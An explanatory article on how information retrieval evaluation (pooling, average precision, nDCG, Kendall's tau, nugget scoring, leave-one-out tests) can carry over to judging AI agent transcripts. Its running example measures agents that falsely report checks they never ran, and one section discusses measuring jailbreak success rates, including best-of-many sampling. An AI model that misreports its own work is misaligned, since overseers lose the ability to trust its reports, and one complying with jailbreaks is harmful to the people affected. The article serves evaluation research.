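# Evaluating open-ended AI behaviour with incomplete judgments: pooling and sampling methods from information retrieval

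## How search engines are evaluated when most documents are never read

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that builds and studies search engines. Its researchers compare search engines by running them on the same requests over the same documents, asking people to judge the results, and turning the judgments into scores. Since the early 1990s, the document sets have been so large that people read only a small fraction of them. Much of the field's effort has gone into choosing that fraction well and working out which conclusions it can support.

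AI agents working on open-ended tasks produce transcripts, which record everything they wrote and did, much faster than experts can read them. Search researchers have a similar shortage of readers, and some of their methods also work for transcripts. Others depend on features of document search that transcripts lack, and telling which methods transfer requires some knowledge of how search engines are evaluated.

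### The Cranfield design

The basic design dates from the 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, was comparing ways of indexing scientific papers. For his second round of tests he built what is now called a test collection: a fixed set of documents, a set of search requests, and a record of which documents are relevant to each request. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes the procedure. Cleverdon took around 200 recent research papers and asked their authors to state the problem each paper addressed as a question. The papers' references supplied 1,400 documents, each cut down to title, authors and abstract. The authors rated their own references for relevance on a five-point scale. Cleverdon's students then checked every document against every question and asked the authors about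 anything new they found. Accounts differ on whether the collection had 221 or 225 questions, but either way the students had more than 300,000 pairs to check.

Once the judgments exist, a researcher can load the documents into a new search engine, submit the requests and score the output without asking anyone to read anything. Each request is a task, and a run is everything one system returns for all the tasks.

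Reading every document soon became impossible. By the mid-1970s, commercial services were searching hundreds of thousands of documents. Research collections stayed far smaller because, according to Sanderson, researchers insisted on knowing the total number of relevant documents for every request. In *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*, Soboroff (2010) puts the practical limit for complete judging at ten or twenty thousand documents. The last fully judged collection Soboroff knew of dated from 1998 and had 43,000 documents and 60 tasks. An average collection from the years that followed has about 800,000 documents and 50 tasks, or 40 million document-task pairs. Judging them all at thirty seconds each would take about 330,000 hours.

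The way round this is called pooling. Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen proposed it in 1975, and a few small collections used it in the 1980s. It became standard practice through TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started in 1992. NIST sends documents and tasks to research groups, which send back their runs. NIST's assessors then read and judge the pool, which is the union of the top-ranked documents, usually the top 100, from the different runs. Buckley and Voorhees reported in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (2004) that a pool contains 1,000 to 2,000 documents per task, or one to three of every thousand in the collection. The rest are unjudged items, and the usual scores count them as not relevant, which is unfair to any later system that retrieves relevant documents from outside the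 pool.

Relevant documents are too rare to find by drawing at random. In the collection from the eighth TREC, a task has an average of 95 known relevant documents among 528,000, so a random draw of 2,000 would contain, on average, about a third of one.

### Scoring a run

Most scores in information retrieval are based on two ratios, precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that are returned. Precision can be calculated by judging only the returned documents, but recall also depends on how many relevant documents were not returned, which is uncertain when judgments are incomplete.

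Two short rankings from Sanderson show how the measures behave. Assessors have graded documents 0 (not relevant), 1 (relevant) or 2 (highly relevant). The collection holds four relevant documents for the task, two graded 1 and two graded 2. Runs X and Y each return all four, plus one non-relevant document, in different orders.

| Rank | X: grade | X: precision so far | X: discounted gain | Y: grade | Y: precision so far | Y: discounted gain |
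|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/2 | 1.00 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3/3 | 1.26 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.43 | 2 | 4/5 | 0.86 |

Both runs have a precision of 4/5 = 0.80 and a recall of 4/4 = 1.00. Neither measure depends on the order of the five documents, though a person reading from the top would prefer X.

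Average precision does depend on order. The evaluator goes down the ranking, notes the precision at each relevant document, adds those values up and divides by R, the number of relevant documents in the whole collection:

$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{item } k \text{ is relevant}} P(k)$$

Here P(k) is the precision over the first k documents. A relevant document that the run did not return adds nothing to the sum but still counts in R. Average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.80)/4 = 0.95 for X and (1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.80)/4 = 0.80 for Y. The mean of this score over all tasks is called mean average precision (MAP), and it was the standard headline figure at TREC for years.

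Average precision treats grades 1 and 2 alike. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes the grades into account. Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, start from the observation that a document further down the list is worth less to a searcher, who may never get to it. They therefore divide each grade by the logarithm of its rank, leave rank 1 undivided, and add up the results:

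$$DCG = rel_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2 i}$$

The sums are 4.69 for X and 3.62 for Y. To normalise, the evaluator divides by the score of a perfect ordering, which here is 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and comes to 5.13. So nDCG is 0.91 for X and 0.71 for Y. (Sanderson prints 0.92 for X, having rounded before dividing.)

A later variant replaces the grade with 2^grade − 1 and divides by log(rank + 1). It gives highly relevant documents more weight and discounts rank 2, which the original formula leaves at full value. Under this variant, the same two rankings score 0.95 and 0.70. Readers therefore need to know which formula produced an nDCG score to interpret it.

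### Comparing two rankings of systems

Whenever someone proposes a cheaper way of judging, the natural check is to see whether it would have led to the same conclusions as the expensive way. Researchers score one set of runs by both methods, rank the runs by each score, and measure how alike the two rankings are with Kendall's tau. For n runs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and D pairs in opposite orders, then

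$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. Ten runs form 45 pairs. Swapping two neighbours reverses the order of one pair, so tau is (44 − 1)/45 = 0.96. Swapping the first run with the last reverses 17 pairs, so tau is (28 − 17)/45 = 0.24. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that tau also equals twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus one.

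By convention, two rankings count as equivalent if their tau is above 0.9 and noticeably different if it is below 0.8. A tau of 0.9 means the rankings agree on the order of 95% of pairs, and a tau of 0.8 means they agree on 90%. The convention goes back to Ellen Voorhees, who managed NIST's retrieval group, and is still in use. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) uses it to declare an automatic judge's rankings equivalent to the reference rankings, with tau values from 0.90 to 0.93, and gives Voorhees's reason for the 0.9 threshold, which is that a more precise comparison is not possible.

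The thresholds for tau are rough, since even two respectable measures can fall short of them when compared with each other. On three TREC collections, with the full pooled judgments, Buckley and Voorhees compared the ranking of runs by MAP with the ranking by precision in the top ten, and got taus of 0.81, 0.73 and 0.72. Tau also depends on which systems are compared. Any method can easily place very poor systems at the bottom, so including them raises tau. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a reported tau of 0.89 between human assessors and UMBRELA, a model judge (a language model that judges items in place of an assessor). Tau fell to 0.84 when the bottom 15 of the 75 systems were removed, which means the two methods disagreed on about 8% of the remaining pairs. One system scored 0.81 with the model judge and 0.63 with the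 humans.

The thresholds are not useful when there are only a handful of systems. Four systems make six pairs, so a single disagreement lowers tau to 0.67. Only perfect agreement can then reach 0.8, even if the two systems that swapped places are practically tied.

### A ranking or a rate

An evaluation can support a claim that one system is better than another, or a claim about an absolute rate, such as that a system succeeds on 62% of tasks. Search evaluation is designed for the first kind of claim. Voorhees writes in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that the absolute score of an effectiveness measure is "not meaningful", and that comparing scores from two different TREC collections is invalid.

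An error that affects every system about equally does little harm to the ranking, as the small example shows. Suppose the collection holds two more documents of grade 1 that nobody read and neither run returned. Precision stays at 0.80, but true recall is 0.67 for both runs, not the 1.00 the evaluator reported. Average precision drops from 0.95 to 0.63 for X and from 0.80 to 0.54 for Y, and nDCG drops to 0.84 for X and 0.65 for Y. Three of the four published measures were too high, and correcting them takes a third off both recall and average precision. The conclusion that X beats Y was still right.

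Scores also depend on factors other than the system, including who judges the documents and how large the collection is. Sanderson recounts a TREC exercise in which seven groups ran their systems on a 20-gigabyte collection and on a 2-gigabyte subset of it. Every group had higher precision in the top 20 on the large collection, by 39% on average, which later analysis attributed to the large collection having more relevant documents to fill the top 20. A perfect score is also an unrealistic standard. According to NIST's *Cranfield Tradition*, a set of teaching slides, agreement between assessors suggests that a person would manage about 65% precision at 65% recall, so a score of 0.65 should not be read as a third short of what is achievable.

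To find out whether search had improved over the years, the developers of the SMART system kept a frozen copy of each version they had entered in the first eight TRECs. They ran every version on every collection, so that they could compare versions within the same collection. Voorhees (2007) reports in *TREC* that the later versions scored about twice as high as the earliest.

Evaluators of AI agents sometimes need accurate rates as well as a ranking. A ranking may be enough for someone choosing between agents, but someone deciding whether an agent is safe to release needs to know how often it misbehaves, because even the best agent may be bad. Suppose four agents succeed on 40%, 45%, 50% and 55% of their tasks, and a lenient model judge passes 12 points too many for each, giving rates of 52%, 57%, 62% and 67%. Tau is 1 because the order is unchanged, even though every rate is wrong. Much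 of the evidence for cheap judging methods is high correlation between rankings, which doesn't show whether the rates are right.

### When the items are transcripts

Evaluating open-ended model output resembles evaluating search results. There is no answer key, because a task like "find out why this program is slow and fix it" has many acceptable outcomes, and judging them takes experts, which is expensive. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes why pooling is poorly suited to generated text. Pooling assumes that all effective systems will find much the same set of relevant documents, but generative models return paraphrases and alternative answers, many of them equally valid and too numerous to assess by hand. Changing one word can also turn a good answer into a bad one.

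Open-ended AI evaluation differs from search mainly in having no finite, shared collection. In search, ten systems can return the same document, and one judgment of it can be used to score all ten, along with any later system that returns it. Two agents almost never produce the same transcript, so evaluators can't directly reuse a judgment of one transcript for another unless they judge something smaller than the whole. They will need to read new transcripts for next year's agent. Recall is also harder to define, because the relevant documents in a collection are a definite set even when nobody knows its size, whereas the acceptable ways to carry out an open-ended task cannot all be listed.

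Suppose an evaluator is testing four agents on the same 500 open-ended tasks. Each agent attempts every task once, which gives four runs and 2,000 transcripts, and each transcript is one item to judge. The budget pays for experts to read 200 transcripts, or 50 per agent if divided evenly. A model judge can read all 2,000, but with errors of unknown size and direction.

The evaluator wants to know each agent's success rate and which agent is best. The evaluator also wants to know the rate of a particular misbehaviour, such as an agent reporting a check that it never carried out. If that happens in 1% of transcripts, there are 20 cases among the 2,000, and 200 transcripts picked at random would contain about two of them. Finally, the evaluator wants some idea of how much misbehaviour everyone missed, which requires a defensible estimate for the 1,800 transcripts that no expert will read.

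## Choosing what to judge and the population it comes from

A judgment of a document is easy to reuse because a script can look up the document's identifier when a later system returns that document. Free text has no such identifier. Two systems that can both answer a question correctly will usually word the answer differently, and a label on one wording doesn't establish whether the other is correct.

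Evaluators of open-ended output therefore have to decide what to judge before they decide how much to judge. They must also choose which population of tasks the results should describe. Collecting more judgments won't make up for a poor choice of either.

### Question answering at TREC

TREC ran into the problem in 1999, when it added a track for systems that answer factual questions directly. A system returned up to five answers per question, each a short string with the identifier of a supporting document. According to NIST's web page *Question Answering Collections*, different runs "very seldom return exactly the same answer strings", and a program cannot easily determine whether a difference in wording matters.

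Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, found that assessors sometimes disagreed about whether a response answered the question, but comparisons between systems stayed stable. They also concluded that a reusable collection is "fundamentally more difficult" to create for answers than for documents, because answers have no equivalent of a document identifier.

NIST offered a partial solution called answer patterns, which are templates written as regular expressions. A script accepts any string that fits one. NIST also released lists of the documents in which assessors had found each answer. Researchers used both to score new systems in two ways. The strict score required a matching string and a listed document, while the lenient score required only the string. NIST had not intended the resources for this purpose, and Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources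 for Question Answering Evaluation*, tested whether they were suitable for it.

For one test, a person searched the collection and found answers to the first 100 questions of TREC 2002. Scored as a run, these answers should have received close to 1.0, but their strict score was 0.53 because the lists held only about four documents per question and omitted many that contained the answer. The lenient score can instead be too high. A system asked for the first black heavyweight champion might correctly return "Jack Johnson" but cite an article that mentions Johnson without saying he was the first. An assessor would mark that answer as unsupported, but the lenient score counts it as correct.

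Lin also removed each group's contributions from the document lists and rescored its runs as though they were new. The best run of TREC 2003 dropped from 0.649 to 0.446 and from first place to seventh. This is pool bias, in which a system scores lower because its good items were never in the pool. Comparisons between two new systems were also unreliable. In the TREC 2002 data, removing both runs' contributions put 230 of 2,211 pairs in the wrong order. In 48 of those pairs, the official scores differed by more than the 0.05 that Voorhees had calculated was needed for a confident conclusion.

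One repair Lin suggested is to start with a known answer and search for documents that contain it. Only 28 documents in the collection contain both "Pompeii" and "Vesuvius", so a person can read them all and list those that say Vesuvius destroyed Pompeii. This fails for "What country is Berlin located in?" because far too many documents match. It also misses documents that give the answer indirectly, such as an article from January 1994 reporting that Friday was the 70th anniversary of Lenin's death. Lin and Katz (2006) later built a reusable collection by hand. All this work depended on answers being a few words long.

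### Judging facts instead of answers

A question like "Who is Christopher Reeve?" calls for a longer answer, and systems can give many acceptable ones. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees describes a pilot study in which assessors judged facts within the answers. Each assessor read all the responses to a question, along with a definition by the question's writer, and listed nuggets. A nugget is a single fact, specific enough for the assessor to decide whether a response contains it. The assessor marked nuggets as vital if a good definition must include them, then checked every response for every nugget.

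The list for Christopher Reeve had six nuggets, of which three were vital: that he was an actor, had an accident and underwent treatment. One response contained two vital nuggets and one other. Recall covers only the vital nuggets, so it was 2/3. Precision was more difficult, because assessors found it unworkable to count all the facts in a response. Voorhees used length as a rough substitute. A response earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contains, vital or not. Precision is 1 if the response stays within its allowance, and otherwise it is the allowance divided by the length. The final score combines precision P and recall R:

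$$F = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 5$$

Setting β to 5 makes recall five times as important as precision. The Reeve response has about 170 characters and an allowance of 300, so its precision is 1 and F is 26 × 0.667 / 25.667 = 0.68. Padding it to 600 characters would halve its precision but lower F only to 0.66.

The pilot had 25 questions and eight runs, and two assessors independently judged every response. Their rankings differed only in the order of two runs with nearly equal scores, but the second assessor scored all eight runs higher, by 0.035 to 0.109. In this small test, nugget scoring ranked the runs dependably, but the scores themselves were less dependable. TREC adopted the method that year for definition questions, which it scored separately from questions asking for a single fact or a list (Voorhees, 2003, *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering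 Track*).

An evaluator can reuse a nugget list on a new system, but a person or program still has to match the nuggets to each new answer. Researchers applied the idea more widely, including to document search, where Pavlu and colleagues built nugget-based test collections in 2012. Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the labour of matching by hand limited the method's use. Language models can now match nuggets with little human labour, and they can write nuggets too.

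Some recent evaluations write nuggets as questions with answers attached. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two documents that put the height of the Statue of Liberty at 305 feet and 93 metres. If nuggets were statements, these would count as two, and a report would need both for full marks. Attaching both figures to one question makes them a single nugget that either figure satisfies. The evaluator can also require all the answers when a complete response needs them.

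### Nuggets in two TREC 2025 tracks

The Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) track at TREC tests systems that search for documents and write an answer from them. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, set 105 tasks, each a few sentences long, and allowed answers of up to 400 words. NIST's assessors covered 22 of the tasks. The most manual version of the procedure still used language models for the first drafts:

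1. Two language models break the task into at most ten subtopics, and people check and edit the list. A task about sport and society, for instance, has "athlete compensation issues" as one subtopic.
2. Assessors grade the retrieved passages from 0 to 4 according to how many subtopics they address.
3. A program called AutoNuggetizer extracts nuggets from the relevant passages. Several language models propose nuggets independently, and GPT-4.1 merges their lists and removes duplicates. The program labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", the latter meaning helpful but not essential.
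4. Assessors rewrite unclear nuggets, split compound ones, correct the importance labels and assign every nugget to a subtopic, adding subtopics where necessary.
5. Assessors read the systems' answers and mark each nugget as fully supported, partially supported or not supported by the answer.

The main score, strict vital recall, is the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports. A second score, coverage, is the share of subtopics with at least one fully supported nugget. Neither score counts partial support. Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate both with five nuggets from the sports task. Three are vital, and the sample answer fully supports one of them and partially supports the other two, so strict vital recall is 1/3. The five nuggets belong to four subtopics, and the answer covers two, so coverage is 1/2.

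The track scored 20 runs this way, with assessors doing all the matching in step 5. The best run had a strict vital recall of 0.39 and covered 70% of subtopics. The track also rescored the runs using GPT-4.1 for the matching and the same edited nuggets. Of the three more automated versions the track tried, this one agreed best with the manual ranking on strict vital recall. But all 20 runs scored 3 to 16 points higher than with human matching, which made their answers look more complete. The run that scored best with human matching rose from 0.39 to 0.48.

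*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a track in which people wrote the nuggets. Systems wrote reports using about four million news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. NIST developed 61 tasks and assessed 34. Assessors first read a pool of the top three documents cited for each report sentence and the top three from each retrieval run. They highlighted useful passages and restated the facts in English, so that colleagues who couldn't read the original language could use them. They then decided what questions a good report should answer and wrote nuggets as questions and answers, averaging 16.0 questions per task.

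The third phase checked whether the cited documents supported the report sentences. This required 25,032 judgments, but because of an error in assigning the work, assessors made only 17,071 of them and a language model made the rest. In the last phase, assessors compared 24,399 report sentences with the nuggets and found that 9,485 mentioned at least one. A nugget counted towards the score only if every document cited by the sentence containing it fully supported that sentence.

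Under this stricter rule, the best run covered 23.2% of the nuggets. Auto-ARGUE, a program that applies the same scoring scheme with a language model, used the same human-written nuggets and scored that run at 42.6%. The human and automatic rankings of the runs also differed, with a tau of 0.55 for nugget coverage.

The length of the list also affects what a recall figure means. In a trial round, Lawrie and colleagues had language models write nuggets from the highlighted passages, which produced 146.1 questions per task. To reach 50% recall on a list that long, a report of 2,000 characters would have to cover about 73 facts, which is probably impossible. With a list of 16, it would have to cover 8.

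Nuggets work well when an evaluator can say in advance what a good answer contains. For the task of finding out why a program is slow and fixing it, "identifies the repeated database query" is a reasonable nugget if that query is the only cause. A nugget describing one fix would penalise an agent that found another. Systems can also learn to anticipate the nuggets, which raises their scores without making the answers better. In Dietz's scheme, people choose the nuggets before a model suggests anything, and the model only tidies the wording and does the matching. The scheme also includes "avoid" nuggets for content that a response should not contain, which could be used to check for some kinds of misbehaviour.

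### Freezing the documents that agents search

Agents that search the live web are also hard to compare, because the web and the commercial services that search it keep changing. If one agent does better than another, it may be because it had a better search service. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by returning to a fixed set of documents.

BrowseComp-Plus starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions with short, checkable answers but no record of the web pages that support them. The researchers gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to find pages supporting every clue. The model failed on 124 questions. For another 137, at least one page would not download, leaving 1,005. Fourteen university students spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages supported each clue and whether a person could answer the whole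 question from them. If not, the students looked for more evidence for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They approved 830 questions.

A collection containing only useful pages would be too easy to search, so Chen and colleagues added distractors. They had a language model split each question into about seven simpler queries, then added the web search results for these queries to the collection. The final collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents with supporting evidence, of which 2.9 contain the answer.

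Since the documents have identifiers, a script can measure how much of the evidence any later agent finds. Evaluators can also change the search tool while keeping the agent the same, which isolates the tool's effect more cleanly than testing on the live web could. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, an established keyword method, and 70.1% with a newer search model.

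Freezing the documents makes judgments of those documents reusable, but not judgments of prose written from them. Scoring in BrowseComp-Plus is manageable because the correct answers are short and known beforehand. Scoring a long report that an agent wrote from the same 100,195 documents would still require nuggets or a reader.

### Items for agents

Evaluators can judge an agent's work at several levels. One option is to judge only the final state, meaning whatever the agent leaves behind when it stops. For the slow program, the evaluator runs the repaired version, times it and checks that it still works. The same tests can be used on every future agent, so they are about as reusable as anything in open-ended evaluation. However, the final state reveals little about how the agent got there. An agent that falsely claims to have run a check can leave the same program as one that ran it.

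Single actions are easy to check when they have a strict format. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) evaluated agents with two tools, which searched a fixed web collection and opened pages. A script can check whether an agent called a tool that exists, supplied the right kind of input and requested a valid address. Agents that searched well did not necessarily write good final reports, so scores for actions cannot replace scores for results. Judging an action alone also leaves out its context. For example, deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it, but a serious failure otherwise.

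Violation rates per action also depend on how many actions an agent takes. If two agents each commit one violation per 100 transcripts, but one takes 20 actions per transcript and the other takes 100, their rates per action are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000. The second agent looks five times as safe because it works in smaller steps.

Reading the whole transcript preserves the context but takes much more work. Dietz points out that giving one overall score to a long response is demanding, and that people tend to refine their standards as they go. A single score also combines qualities that an evaluator may need to assess separately. An agent that fixes the program and lies about testing it might get a middling score, which would hide both the fix and the lie.

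The alternative is to ask whether the transcript contains a named behaviour, such as reporting a check that never took place. The written definition can be reused like a nugget, and disagreements about it are easier to trace. But judges still have to read the whole transcript to decide that the behaviour is absent, and the label doesn't cover misbehaviour that nobody thought to name. If experts are already reading complete transcripts, it makes sense for them to record several specific labels and note anything unexpected.

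### Which tasks the rate describes

A rate also depends on which tasks the agent attempted. The sampling frame is the list or process from which an evaluator draws items, and it determines the population that an estimate describes. Suppose two agents both report checks they never ran more often on long tasks than on short ones. The table gives hypothetical rates for a benchmark in which 50% of tasks are long and for everyday use in which 10% are.

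| Agent | Short tasks | Long tasks | Benchmark | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 5% | 2.75% | 0.95% |
| B | 1% | 3% | 2.00% | 1.20% |

Agent A is worse on the benchmark but better in everyday use. Both sets of figures are correct. Judging more benchmark transcripts would make the benchmark rates more precise without bringing them closer to the everyday rates.

Logged use is the natural sampling frame for estimating how often something happens to users. A random sample from last month's logs can support an estimate for the tasks logged that month, but not for users whose activity wasn't recorded or for tasks that people will attempt only with a better agent. Data described as coming from logs may not be a random sample of them. Xu and colleagues, for example, used questions from the Bing search engine's logs, but people had selected those questions because answering them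 required information from several sources.

A benchmark contains the tasks its designers chose, and that selection may have changed several times. The 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus are the ones for which a model or a student could assemble complete evidence, and the 436 missing questions may well be harder. In the TREC RAG track, language models wrote the tasks from groups of related searches, and NIST's assessors chose which 22 to judge according to their own preferences. The resulting scores are useful for comparing systems on those 22 tasks, but they don't support a statistical estimate of performance on all 105, let alone on what people ask in general.

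Prompts found by an adversary are different again, because the adversary was looking for failures. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, which may be all a developer needs to start fixing it. The percentage of attacks that succeed is much harder to interpret, because it depends on what the attackers wanted, how hard they tried and how they counted.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this problem for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a population quantity. To define that quantity, an evaluator must specify what counts as success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources. The evaluator must also specify how to combine several attempts at one request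 into a single result.

Their main example comes from an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a rival on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat model. The rival method spent 500 steps refining its prompt, but then got just one response from the model for each harmful request. The new method generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the final verdict. The higher figure therefore comes close to measuring how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds. If a single response succeeds with probability p, and responses are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

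$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is 0.98. A request that works once in a hundred tries would therefore almost always count as a success for the method that gets 392 tries, and almost never for the other. The two success rates measure different things, so comparing them cannot show which method is more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repeating requests without any jailbreak. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 0.31 for 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, with one response to each. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each request, at a setting that makes the output more varied, and counted a request as successful if any response was. This raised the rate to 0.83. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 0.88, but with a different judge, so the comparison is approximate.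 Much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from asking many times.

The requests may not represent the harm they are supposed to measure. The same set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered compliance a clear violation of OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities; they considered seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such a set doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

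Even with identical requests and counting rules, a judge can make more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, on one system than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true success rate of 0.50, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge's errors are mostly successes marked as failures on the first system and failures marked as successes on the second.

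### Writing the choices down

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by writing down what to measure before anyone reads a transcript. The plan for the running example of four agents and 500 tasks might go as follows.

1. **Define the item and its labels.** Each item is one complete transcript, including the final state of the agent's work. It gets one label for success and another for false reports. A false report occurs when the agent claims to have run a check and the transcript contains no record of it. One such claim is enough for a positive label, and further claims in the same transcript do not add to the count. The evaluator also has to decide whether misstating the result of a real check belongs in the same category.

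2. **List the frame.** It consists of all 2,000 transcripts, including those in which the agent crashed or ran out of time. The evaluator records where the 500 tasks came from and why any candidates were left out. If the tasks are a random sample of logged use, the results can support an estimate for those logs. If someone picked them by hand, the results describe these 500 tasks, and applying them more widely is a matter of judgment.

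3. **Fix the conditions.** These include the version of each agent, its tools, its time limit and the number of attempts, which here is one. They also include any help that the agent receives from a person.

4. **Write the target quantity as a formula.** For agent a, let y be 1 if the attempt at task t succeeded and 0 if it did not. The success rate is

$$\theta_a = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{t=1}^{500} y_{a,t}$$

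The false-report rate has the same form, with the other label in place of y. It needs to be calculated separately for each agent. If all 20 cases behind an overall rate of 1% came from one agent, that agent's rate would be 4% and the others' would be zero.

5. **Draft the sentence that the evaluation should support.** For example: "In one attempt at each of these 500 tasks, agent B reported a check it had not run in x% of transcripts." If the people deciding whether to release the agent need a sentence about everyday use, the evaluator should find that out now, while it is still possible to choose different tasks.

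The phrase "in one attempt" is necessary in that sentence. If another team lets the agent try each task ten times and counts every task with at least one false report, a rate of 1% per attempt becomes 9.6% per task, even though the agent is no less honest. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that every task carries the same risk.

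## Building a pool and testing it on systems left out

After deciding what to judge, an evaluator has to find candidates. Search evaluators find them by pooling, so what the assessors see depends on which systems contribute and how much each submits.

### Depth-k pooling

The standard version is depth-k pooling, where k is the number of documents taken from each run. For each task, the organisers follow five steps:

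1. Take the top k documents from every contributing run. TREC has usually set k at 100.
2. Merge the lists and delete duplicates, so that a document in thirty runs appears once.
3. Hide where each document came from. Slides from CLEF (2020), TREC's European counterpart, show a pool sorted by document number, an order that gives assessors no hint of which system returned a document or how highly it ranked.
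4. Have an assessor judge everything in the pool.
5. Treat every document outside the pool as not relevant.

Soboroff calls step 5 the pooling assumption and says it is clearly untrue, though it may still be close enough to the truth to be useful. Aslam and Pavlu explain in *A Practical Sampling Strategy for Efficient Retrieval Evaluation* that with many runs and a large k, a relevant document is unlikely to fall below rank k in every run. They also consider the method fair to contributors, because assessors judge at least the top k documents from each one.

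The eighth TREC, in 1999, received 129 runs for 50 tasks. Its assessors made 86,830 judgments, or about 1,740 per task. The collection had about 528,000 documents, so they judged roughly 0.3% of the 26.4 million document-task pairs. Even that would take more than 700 hours at thirty seconds per judgment.

Other pooling strategies are designed to find relevant documents with less reading, for example by returning to whichever run has just supplied one. *Fixed-Cost Pooling Strategies* (Lipani, Losada and colleagues, 2021) compared 22 strategies on nine TREC collections and found that the choice significantly changed how much judging was needed to build an unbiased collection. Slides from NIST present a more cautious view, that the need for unbiased judgments counts against the newer schemes. If a strategy favours systems that supply relevant documents early, assessors will read less from a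 system that finds relevant documents of another kind.

### What the early pools missed

In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) found that TREC's comparisons between systems appeared reliable, but that its recall estimates were too high because assessors had probably never seen many of the relevant documents.

Both can be true because, according to NIST, the additional relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across tasks. Every system lost about as much as the others, so their order stayed the same, as it did for runs X and Y. Measured recall was least accurate on a few tasks with many relevant documents.

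*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) describes a much harder test of the eighth TREC's pool, in which researchers ran neural search models on the collection some twenty years after it was built. These models work very differently from the systems of the 1990s, and they returned documents that nobody had judged. TREC assessors read those documents and found that the vast majority were not relevant.

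The pool benefited from its depth and from the diversity of the contributing runs, some of which were manual, meaning that people took part in the searching. The manual runs found many relevant documents that the other runs missed. But *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* warns that "use deep pools over highly effective runs" is hard advice to follow. Organisers can't ensure in advance that runs will be effective, and half a million documents is now a modest collection.

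### Leaving a contributor out

CLEF distinguishes a fair collection from a reusable one. A fair collection has no bias against the systems that helped to build it, while a reusable collection is also fair to systems that had no part in it. Evaluators can test for reusability without waiting twenty years by pretending that one contributor never took part:

1. Score all the systems with the full set of judgments.
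2. Choose a contributor and find the relevant items that it alone put in the pool.
3. Delete those judgments, which turns the items into unjudged ones, and score all the systems again.
4. Record how far the contributor's score fell and how many pairs of systems changed places.
5. Restore the judgments and repeat the test with the next contributor.

If J is the full set of relevant items and U is the part that only contributor g found, the fall in g's score s is

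$$\Delta_g = s_g(J) - s_g(J \setminus U)$$

A large fall in score means that a similar new system would have received an unfairly low score. The contributor left out should be a whole research group or a family of related systems, because two runs from one laboratory often return nearly the same documents. Removing the documents that only one of those runs found changes very little while the other run remains in the pool.

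On the eighth TREC's main collection, leaving a whole group out of the pool changed scores by 0.8% on average, no more than switching assessors can. On a 2001 collection for cross-language search, the average change was 8%. Lin's test on question answering used the same idea.

### Collections that outgrow their pools

In 2005, TREC reused 50 old tasks with a new collection, AQUAINT, which had 1.03 million news stories, about twice as many documents as the old collection. Assessors judged the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs, and everyone expected this to produce a good pool.

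One run, from Sabir Research, scored only slightly above the median but contributed 405 relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs had put in the pool. In the leave-out test, removing those documents lowered its mean average precision from 0.266 to 0.202.

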